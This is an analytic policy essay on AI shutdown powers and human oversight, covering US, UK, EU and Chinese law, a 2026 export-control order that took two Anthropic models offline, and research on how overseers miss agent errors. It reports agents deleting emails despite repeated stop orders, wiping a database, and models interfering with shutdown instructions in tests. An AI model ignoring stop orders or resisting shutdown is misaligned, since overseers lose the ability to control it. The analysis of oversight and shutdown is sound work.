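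Federal preemption means federal law overrides state law. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that a uniform national standard would avoid a patchwork of state rules. This concern is reasonable for a shutdown law in particular, because a developer usually runs the same model for customers in every state.

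The bill does not mention shutdown capability among the three areas, so California could probably still require developers to be able to stop their models. It might also keep a power to order them to do so, although developers would surely argue in court that a state order interfered with the federal scheme. An earlier draft from the same sponsors would have restricted states much more. Roll Call (2026) reported in June that it would have preempted state laws related to AI development for three years.

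However, the three areas do cover most of the provisions that would make California's proposed duty effective. Requiring developers to let an outside organisation test the switch would be third-party verification, and requiring them to send the state their shutdown procedures would be disclosure about how they manage catastrophic risk. The proposed 48-hour deadline for reporting incidents would also be lost. California might keep the shutdown duty and the power to order shutdowns, but be unable to check compliance and lack the reports it would need to decide when to order one.

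The bill's exceptions would not help much here. One protects generally applicable laws, roughly those that do not single out AI. According to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, experts agree on very little about what that phrase means, but a duty to be able to shut down frontier models is hard to describe as anything except a law about AI. Another exception protects state rules for deployers and users, so California could still require an electricity company to give its engineer a stop button for the agent, much as the EU does.

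### Where the bills stand

In late November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. If it does not pass in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress, it will lapse in early January and Lieu will have to reintroduce it. He will be in a stronger position in the new Congress because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-ranking post and their party will control both chambers. But President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Giella suggests Trump might reconsider on AI, one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

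The FRONTIER Act has been before two other House committees since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its preemption clause may not survive. AFP's *California governor signs order to explore AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Newsom justified his September order by saying Trump was doing nothing about the problem. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead set a federal floor, overriding weaker state laws and leaving more protective ones in place. She had not published the bill text by the end of the month.

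## Shutdown orders through data centres, product law and export controls

A government without a kill switch law can still try to stop an AI system by ordering a data centre to switch off, making a supplier recall its product, or using export controls to forbid a developer from giving certain people access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, and two of Anthropic's models went offline worldwide. EU regulators already have recall powers, and British politicians have proposed an off switch for data centres.

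### A British switch for data centres

The UK government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten security rules for companies providing essential services. Labour MP Alex Sobel tried to add a shutdown power to it through new clause 12, set out in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). Eleven other MPs from several parties supported the proposal. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the campaign group's work with Sobel on it.

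The clause would have allowed ministers to make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system it runs. The powers would have existed only once ministers made those regulations.

The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had contributed, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

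If hackers used a hosted model to break into the control systems of twenty electricity companies, the Secretary of State could act before anyone lost power, because the catastrophe only has to be reasonably likely. The AI Kill Switch Act in the US might not cover this case, since the model would be doing what its users wanted.

However, the clause applies only after a compromise has happened. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, as saying that the clause would also help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. The text does not support this, because a model still in development may not have compromised anything, and the clause covers only AI made available to many people in the UK or to essential services. It mentions superintelligent AI only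 among the subjects of a six-monthly report to Parliament.

The regulations would have to require data centre operators to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure communication channel for the Secretary of State, and hold regular emergency exercises. Before restarting after a shutdown, an operator would have to report the incident and take steps to prevent another. The exercises are a clear advantage over California's SB 1047, which did not require them.

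Switching off a whole data centre is a blunt measure, because the building that runs the dangerous model may also hold a hospital's records and a supermarket's payroll. The clause does not require the Secretary of State to consider these other uses. Ordering the shutdown of a single AI system would be better, but an operator that rents out servers may not know which servers run it. Sobel's version put the duty to prepare only on data centre operators, although the developer is usually the one that could stop the model selectively.

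One advantage of directing a shutdown order at a data centre is that nobody has to work out who controls the model. If the stolen copy in the electricity example were on a rented server in a London data centre, the data centre's operator could cut it off without the developer's help. The order would not affect the repair contractor's computer in the depot, and the hosted service might move to servers in another country.

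Within seven days of an order, the Secretary of State would have to report to Parliament and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. The High Court could also cancel or change the requirements and order compensation, but the clause attaches this remedy to the government's enforcement powers, such as closing premises when it suspects that an operator has broken the rules on equipment and exercises. An operator that obeyed the original order would probably have to rely on ordinary judicial review. Computer Weekly reported that operators would get as much notice as possible, but the text only requires notice of action that the government has already taken.

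### The version in the House of Lords

Computer Weekly reported that the government had not endorsed Sobel's clause. The bill already contains a general power to give regulated companies directions for national security purposes, so ministers may think a separate shutdown power is unnecessary. MPs debated the clause on 16 June 2026, and UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists a Lords version of the bill dated the next day. That version did not include the clause, so Lord Clement-Jones proposed a revised one, supported by Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding.

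The text in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) fixes some of the problems. It extends the duties to "AI providers", meaning anyone who makes AI systems available on a substantial scale in the UK, so a developer would need its own shutdown equipment and exercises. Breaking the rules could lead to two years in prison, whereas Sobel's clause created an offence without specifying a penalty.

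The revised definition of an emergency also covers AI that operates from a data centre, even if no outsider can use it. An internal test model that attacked other companies could therefore trigger the power if the danger was catastrophic. But the Secretary of State could stop the model only by shutting down the data centre, because the power to stop an individual AI system still covers only widely deployed ones.

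The drafting has two mistakes, both easy to fix. The offence covers failing to prepare for an order but not refusing to obey one, so the government would have to use another provision to penalise a refusal. The new subsection on prison terms also shifted the numbering, and nobody corrected the cross-references, so the duty to give companies notice of enforcement action now refers to the list of penalties.

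Lord Clement-Jones proposed a separate power for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The Institute could set safety standards for certain frontier systems, inspect them, and require a company to suspend any that fell short. It could act without waiting for an attack, when a system's capabilities posed a material risk to the networks behind essential services. If testers found the sensor fault in the control-room model, the Institute could have the model suspended before it caused a blackout. This seems a better way to deal with a known defect than the last-resort power, which is better suited to an emergency already under way.

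As of 26 August 2026, both Lords proposals were on the list of amendments for the Grand Committee, and neither was law. Peers do not vote in a Grand Committee, so an amendment can pass that stage only if nobody objects. Without the government's support, an amendment's backers would have to try again at a later stage.

### Recall under the EU AI Act

Article 79 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, uses the EU's ordinary method for dealing with unsafe products. A national regulator that has reason to think an AI system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the regulator must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline the regulator sets, which can be at most 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the regulator can restrict, withdraw or recall the system in its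 own country. Other EU governments and the European Commission then have three months to object.

The Act defines a withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. If a regulator withdrew the control-room agent, the vendor could not sell it to anyone else, but the agent already running at the electricity company would keep opening and closing switches.

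A recall goes further, since it covers returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. For an agent that depends on the vendor's servers, this could amount to a shutdown order, because the vendor can disable it for every customer at once. But if everything is installed on the electricity company's own computers, the vendor may only be able to ask the company to switch the agent off. The Act defines a recall as a measure "aiming to achieve" these results, so a recall can be under way while many copies are still running, just as a recalled toaster keeps working until its owner unplugs it. This delay makes a recall a poor way to stop an agent that is already doing damage.

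The process is also slow for an emergency. The regulator can set a deadline of a few hours, but it first has to learn of the problem and evaluate the system. Until December 2027 it will have few rules to enforce against high-risk systems, because the Digital Omnibus postponed most of them. Article 82 separately covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous.

Article 93 gives the European Commission a similar power over general-purpose models. The Commission can request that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can hold talks with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding.

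The Act defines recall only for systems, so it is unclear what recalling a model would involve. A developer could presumably stop its hosted copy and ask the cloud company to stop the licensed one. Recall means very little for the downloaded copy, because a contractor who returned the file would still have the original in the depot. Article 93 is also addressed to the provider, not the contractor.

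### China's binding and non-binding rules

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, allow the authorities to order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one. This power is binding, but it depends on a breach of the rules, many of which concern what a model may generate. The measures cover only services offered to the public in China, so they do not apply to a model that a company uses purely for its own research.

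China's official advice on emergency stops is more specific but has less legal force. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, recommends keeping AI under human control and having circuit breakers for extreme situations, meaning mechanisms that cut off a system when it becomes dangerous. The framework is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself an offence. China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is binding and calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks, but its article on AI does not require a stop mechanism.

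### How export controls stopped two American models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company disabled both models for everyone within hours, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

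The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the order was justified. Rozenshtein describes the government's account, given by the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, that Anthropic had refused either to fix a grave flaw in Fable's safeguards or to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working exploit in the report behind the order. Anthropic has an interest in this finding, but if it is right, withdrawing Fable denied attackers very little.

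The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence to export something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation covers exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

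Both grounds depend on whether using a hosted model counts as exporting it. When a user in Norway queries the model, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Mayer Brown points out that official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. The House of Representatives also passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that the existing rules do not cover it.

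The government's best reply is probably that a foreign company could obtain some of a model's abilities through distillation, without ever seeing its weights. The company would ask the model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the US still excludes that version. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. That could justify controls on dangerous answers, but it is a weak basis for cutting off foreigners who use the model for harmless tasks.

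The order's breadth is also hard to reconcile with the second ground, because the regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter covered foreign nationals from every country, including Anthropic's employees. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had often used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never on this scale.

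An American customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

### Quick to issue, uncertain in effect

An "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Even the AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult two other officials before acting.

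The letter also stopped copies of Fable outside Anthropic's own service. When the controls ended, the company still had to restore the model on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In the electricity example, a similar order would probably have taken both the hosted copy and the backup offline. A company that sells access to a model already needs a way to refuse access, so hosted models are likely to have a basic off switch whether or not legislators require one.

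But the order restricted access only for foreign nationals, and Americans lost access because Anthropic could not check nationality. If a developer starts checking its customers' nationality, a similar order might leave the model running throughout the US. A faulty agent in an Ohio control room could then keep opening switches while the developer complied with the order.

Export controls are therefore suited to keeping a dangerous capability from a foreign government, but they are a poor tool for stopping a model that is malfunctioning at home. They are also much less useful once a developer has published the weights, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls on such models can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

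Lifting the order was harder than imposing it. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government expanded early access to important new models, and staff and computing power for testing them. Some of these commitments may be good for safety, but a company whose main product is offline can't easily refuse them. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a trusted way to judge such risks and of proportionate remedies for them.

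### From one order to a licensing system

The order changed how other companies release their models. On 26 June, while the controls were still in place, OpenAI announced that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It received approval for a broad launch in July. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had called for voluntary cooperation and stated that it did not create any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that cooperation stopped being voluntary once companies saw what happened to Anthropic.

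Kessler came close to confirming this at the July hearing. When asked how the government would get the next company to come forward, he said developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Such a power can affect a company's decisions even if the government never uses it again.

The Center for American Progress, which is critical of Trump, worries that an administration could give its political allies early access to a new model or hold back a competitor's. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but it wants Congress to provide that power openly, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Anthropic's June statement similarly accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

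The administration reportedly finished its current voluntary framework in early August but has not published it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had been allowed to read it. An electricity company choosing a model for its control room cannot find out what might lead the administration to withdraw that model.

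## Whether the overseer notices and acts in time

Stop buttons and shutdown orders do nothing until somebody sees a reason to use them, as the Knight Capital and Hugging Face incidents showed.

### The arithmetic of delay

Before a harmful system stops, its overseer has to notice that something is wrong, decide to stop it, and then actually stop it. If the system does harm at a steady rate, the total is simple to calculate:

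harm done = rate of harm × (noticing delay + deciding delay + stopping delay)

Suppose the control-room agent develops a fault and takes two harmful actions a second. If the engineer notices after ten minutes, the agent has already taken 1,200. She spends two minutes checking that the fault is real, which adds 240 actions. She then spends three minutes on the phone getting a colleague to cancel the agent's password, which adds 360 and brings the total to 1,800.

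With a stop button that works in one second, the stopping delay accounts for 2 actions instead of 360. The total falls from 1,800 to 1,442, so the button prevents only about a fifth of the harm. If the overseer had no button but noticed after one minute, the total would be 720.

Most of the legal duties in force or under discussion shorten the stopping delay. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires that the overseer be able to notice anomalies, but it sets no time limit for noticing them. Written shutdown conditions, which California's SB 1047 would have required, could shorten the deciding delay. Officials can't order a shutdown until they hear of the problem. In the 15 days that California's SB 53 normally allows for reporting, the faulty agent would take about 2.6 million actions, and even in the proposed 48 hours it would take nearly 350,000.

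The longest delay sometimes comes after the overseer has noticed a problem and decided to act. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails she could delete. It began deleting them in bulk, according to Krebs on Security (2026). She had told it not to act without her permission, but it lost that instruction when it condensed a long conversation. The screenshot that Willison (2026) reproduced shows that she asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing and ordered it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer. Yue noticed and decided almost at once, so a stop command that worked from her phone would have saved most of the emails she lost after her first order.

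An AI agent can sometimes do damage faster than any human could stop it. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, describes an agent that erased a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's account of losing 48,218 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, an overseer who noticed, decided and stopped the agent within five seconds would still have lost more than 2,300 files. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches may not work for agents that act at superhuman speed, and that their actions may be impossible to reverse.

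### What overseers miss

People tend to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI.

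In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 40 policies that prescribed such oversight and concluded that people are unable to do what the policies require, though policymakers have often assumed they can. Later research mostly supports his conclusion but suggests that the overseer's expertise and incentives matter a lot.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes one of the largest experiments on this, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game that measured whether they repaid a loan. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one person to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs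 of these people. One group of professionals decided alone, another saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, in 55% of cases according to the summary by Gaudeul and colleagues. For a choice between two people, that rate does not suggest blind obedience. Worryingly, though, they were no more sceptical of the generic AI than of the other, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

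Some participants may have noticed the bias and followed the advice anyway because of how they were paid. The professionals earned more if the people they chose did more sums or repaid more, and the generic AI predicted this more accurately than the other AI. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. For a stop rule, noticing bias and accepting it is no more reassuring than failing to notice it, because a recruiter who thinks a biased tool is good for business won't switch it off.

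Some evidence, however, suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while the four that did not find it all tested experts on work that resembled their own. The engineer in the control room is such an expert, so she would probably do better than most experimental subjects, at least while she still practises the job herself.

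### Checking an agent's work

The most relevant experiment for AI agents is probably the one in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six short tasks each, which a coding agent carried out. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, contained a fault that made the automatic checks fail in another third, and contained a silent fault that the checks did not catch in the rest. The researchers had warned everyone that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

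Participants found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent faults. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did some checking beyond the compulsory minimum in 65 of the 71 tasks, but much of it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In five cases, a participant produced a result that exposed the fault but didn't notice the fault. A log of the engineer's clicks would therefore be very weak evidence of whether she was really overseeing the agent.

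An obvious failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at most. The result is still worrying for control rooms, where an agent may work correctly for months before it fails.

An overseer who watches the agent closely can miss problems elsewhere. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising a web agent focused on the path it had chosen and noticed less of the page around it. The engineer might similarly follow every step of a switching sequence and miss an overloaded line elsewhere.

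These are mostly laboratory results. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on oversight for relying largely on artificial checking tasks and conceptual arguments, and the tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* took minutes and had little at stake. The share of silent faults that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. The 39% average is therefore a poor guide to what an engineer would catch, but these limitations less easily explain the gap between confidence and performance.

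### How often people step in

Data from real use is scarcer, and much of it comes from the companies that sell agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns (continuous stretches of work), and experienced users in about 9%. As users gained experience, the share of sessions in which they let it act without asking permission rose from roughly 20% to over 40%.

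Anthropic's interpretation is that people stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. That is plausible, but a higher interruption rate doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments. People most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping the agent from doing damage was not among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented it. The data also covers only one product, used mainly by programmers, whose work is unusually easy to test and undo.

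On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. When an agent asks because it is unsure, no time is lost waiting for the overseer to notice a problem. But an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask, and that is when the overseer most needs to notice the problem herself.

Requiring approval for every action doesn't ensure that overseers notice problems either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests for approval and become less attentive as the requests pile up. The high acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of poor oversight, since most of the requests were presumably harmless. The approvals protect users only if the 7% they refuse includes the dangerous requests. Anthropic advises legislators not to require human approval of every action. Such a rule would obviously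 inconvenience the company, but the evidence on fatigue suggests that its advice is right.

Once someone has noticed a problem, their authority to act matters more than their attention. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of an air traffic control room in which both controllers and their supervisors may immediately override the AI's recommendations or disable a malfunctioning system. Overseers also need to know when to use this authority, and participants in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for better guidance on that.

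### One person, many agents

A company that buys agents to save labour will not want to pay a separate engineer to watch each one. If one engineer watches 20 agents, looking at each for 30 seconds in turn, a full round takes ten minutes. An agent that goes wrong just after she moves on will run for nine and a half minutes before she looks at it again, and at two actions a second it will take 1,140 actions. This assumes that she spots the fault as soon as she looks and that no other agent needs more than 30 seconds of her time.

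*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that agents already do too much, too fast, for the legally responsible person to control, and that the problem becomes acute with many agents. Programmers have reached this point before most other professions. For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once, most commonly three. The developers most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, the two signals that call for an immediate response.

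The researchers then built a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing and flags those that need attention. In a test with 16 developers, it let them supervise an average of one more agent at peak and finish 63% more work. The developers did not feel significantly more in control of the agents or more successful at redirecting them. Better dashboards may therefore lead companies to assign more agents to each person, with each agent no better supervised.

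### Automatic triggers and false alarms

If people are too slow, software can do some of the noticing and deciding. The simplest automatic trigger is a fixed limit. For example, the electricity company could program its network controls to cut the agent off if it operates more than ten switches in a minute. No one has to judge whether the agent is misbehaving, and the delay is close to zero for any fault that pushes the agent over the limit. A limit that only slows the agent down also helps, because it reduces the rate of harm in the formula. An agent held to one action every ten seconds can take 60 actions during ten minutes of inattention, instead of 1,200.

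Fixed limits miss a single disastrous command, and they can interfere with legitimate work, such as rerouting power in a storm. More sophisticated triggers assess what each action would do. Claude Code, for example, has an optional filter that uses an AI model to block actions it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic found that the filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones, although the second figure comes from a small sample.

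Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, most alarms can be false if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The filter catches about 8 of those, but it also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40. Only 8 of the 48 alarms, or one in six, are real. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, about one alarm in 50 is real.

At two actions a second, this filter would raise a false alarm roughly every two minutes. If each one shut down the control-room agent, the electricity company would soon disconnect the filter. If the alarms went to the engineer instead, she would learn to dismiss them, including the real ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more alarms to a tiring reviewer can make oversight less safe. A less sensitive filter would raise fewer false alarms but miss more than 17% of the dangerous actions.

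Anthropic's solution is to let the agent keep working after a single alarm. When the filter blocks an action, the agent has to find another way to do the task. It stops and waits for the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in all, and if there is no user to ask, the program ends. This seems a sensible pattern for other agents, but the thresholds would need to change, because a harmless agent taking two actions a second would reach its twentieth false alarm after about 42 minutes.

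A false stop also does much more harm in some uses than in others. A coding agent that halts for no reason wastes a few minutes. If the control-room agent halts in the middle of a storm, the engineer suddenly has to run the network by hand, perhaps for the first time in weeks. Legislators who want automatic stops should therefore let the threshold vary with the use, and require a safe state for false stops as well as real ones.

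### The false-comfort argument

Some critics think oversight rules can do harm. In their view, a legislature allows a risky system because a person will be watching it, but that person cannot realistically catch its mistakes. Everyone else relaxes, and the company can blame the overseer when something goes wrong. *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (Green and co-author, 2021) argues along these lines and urges policymakers not to treat human involvement as a cure for the harms of algorithms. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes keeping a human in the loop as the default and politically reassuring answer in current US policy on government AI.

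Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that overseeing automation erodes people's ability to oversee it. Better automation gives people less practice, so they are least able to take over when they are most needed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and her co-authors also argue that developers and deployers should share the burden of oversight, which falls almost entirely on users.

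After a blackout, investigators might correctly report that the control-room engineer had a working stop button and did not press it for ten minutes, but omit that her employer had given her 20 agents to watch. The EU's staffing duty sets no maximum workload, so the electricity company could argue that it had complied.

The usual reply is that companies can train and support overseers better. Mitchell and her co-authors themselves recommend training people to recognise fatigue, rotating them, and building in pauses that make them think. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum workload for each reviewer, above which the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. It also proposes inserting known errors into the work to measure how many the overseers catch.

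Some evidence suggests that this would help. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them how their first solutions turned out. Practice may explain part of the gain. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine also point to successful oversight outside the laboratory, such as drivers who took over from autonomous cars in time and British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice. They still want the AI Act to require tests of human oversight, because oversight fails in many other applications.

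The false-comfort argument is convincing against a law that requires only a stop button, but it is a poor reason not to require a button at all, as Yue would presumably agree. The remedies cost money, however, and a company that has met its legal duty by installing a button has little incentive to pay for them. A law could change that by requiring deployers to test their overseers as well as their buttons. The electricity company might introduce a fault on a simulated network during an ordinary shift, without warning, and time how long the engineer took to notice it, decide what to do and stop the agent. If noticing took her ten minutes, the company would have to give her fewer agents to oversee or install an automatic trigger, and a faster button would not count as a remedy.

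## What happens when a hosted model is switched off

Suppose the developer's staff conclude that an update has made the model misread certain sensor data, and they decide to switch it off for every customer. The electricity company's agent is halfway through rerouting power around a fallen line. The developer controls only some of the things that now have to stop.

### From the decision to the last scheduled job

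The developer can refuse new requests almost at once, which also stops agents that are already running. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, advertised Anthropic's Fable 5 as able to work for extended periods without intervention, but even an agent on an all-night task can't get past its current step once the model stops responding.

Requests that the model is already answering continue unless the developer cuts them off. Letting them finish may take seconds or many minutes. Cutting off answers is routine. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a page of technical documentation, states that customers pay for whatever the model produced before a safety filter blocked the rest. But an incomplete answer can be dangerous. If the model was sending six switch operations and the connection ended after the fourth, the agent's software might carry out those four and leave a district disconnected. The software should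 discard any list that arrives incomplete, and only the company that wrote it can ensure that it does.

The control-room agent uses a key from the developer to call the model and an account from the electricity company to operate the switches. The developer can revoke the key, but only the company can close the account. Closing the account protects the network better because it works whichever model the agent is using. However, cancelling the account's password may not end a session that has already begun, because many systems check a password once and then keep the session open for hours. The company also has to look for any other accounts the agent may have created during its work.

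The software that drives the agent is still running on the company's own server. With no model to answer it, the software may keep retrying or turn to a substitute. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, Willison received an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Cosmic, a software firm, warned its customers in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026) that any agents rerouted to Opus 4.8 would stay there until someone switched them back. Rerouting is convenient for an agent that drafts web pages, but in the control room, a model nobody had tried on this network would now be operating the switches. To stop the agent as well as the model, the electricity company has to halt the software.

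Scheduled jobs are the easiest to forget. Suppose that at midnight the agent set a small program to close two switches at four o'clock, when it expected demand to fall. That program doesn't depend on the model or the agent, so it will run on time, two hours after the supposed shutdown, unless the company's administrators find and cancel it.

Some models have interfered with shutdown instructions in tests, so none of these steps should depend on the model's cooperation.

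### What the agent leaves behind

Even after all this, the agent's earlier work remains. Last week it installed a script on the substation computers to correct faulty readings, and the script is still making the wrong corrections. It ordered two transformers, which the supplier will deliver and invoice unless the company cancels in time. Worst of all, ten minutes ago it messaged a repair crew that a line was dead. Switching off the model doesn't recall the message, so somebody has to telephone the crew.

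*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident response plan for AI developers, distinguishes containing an incident from fixing its cause. For example, suppose a user designs a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. Disabling the user's account contains the incident if the user has kept the design private, but not if they have already circulated it. Even then, fixing the model may still be worthwhile because it prevents the next such incident.

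The electricity company can make the clean-up much easier by having the agent's name attached to every script, scheduled job, message and purchase it makes, so that staff can list them in minutes. European trading firms already have to trace each order to an algorithm for a similar reason. Without labels, the engineer would have to work out which of several thousand files and jobs came from the agent, in the middle of the night, while the crew was on its way to the line.

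### Copies that a partner runs

The developer also has to stop the licensed copy that serves as the agent's automatic backup. If the fault is in the weights, that copy has it too.

The June withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 required action from a cloud company and resellers as well as Anthropic. Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic asked AWS to cut off all users in all regions. Vercel, a reseller that passes its customers' requests on to many developers' models, suspended Fable on its own gateway, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*.

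The shutdown took several hours. According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government telephoned at 1 pm Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic did not meet that deadline. The formal letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. A copy of the AWS status notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) is timed at 9:26 pm. Willison was running a script that called the model about once a minute, and he lost access through Anthropic's own service at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

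A faulty control-room agent that took two harmful actions a second would have taken more than 33,000 in that time. This delay is probably a poor guide to how fast Anthropic could stop a model in an emergency, since the company thought the order was a mistake and presumably spent some of the evening reviewing it with lawyers. But it suggests that a law requiring a "prompt" shutdown should specify when timing begins.

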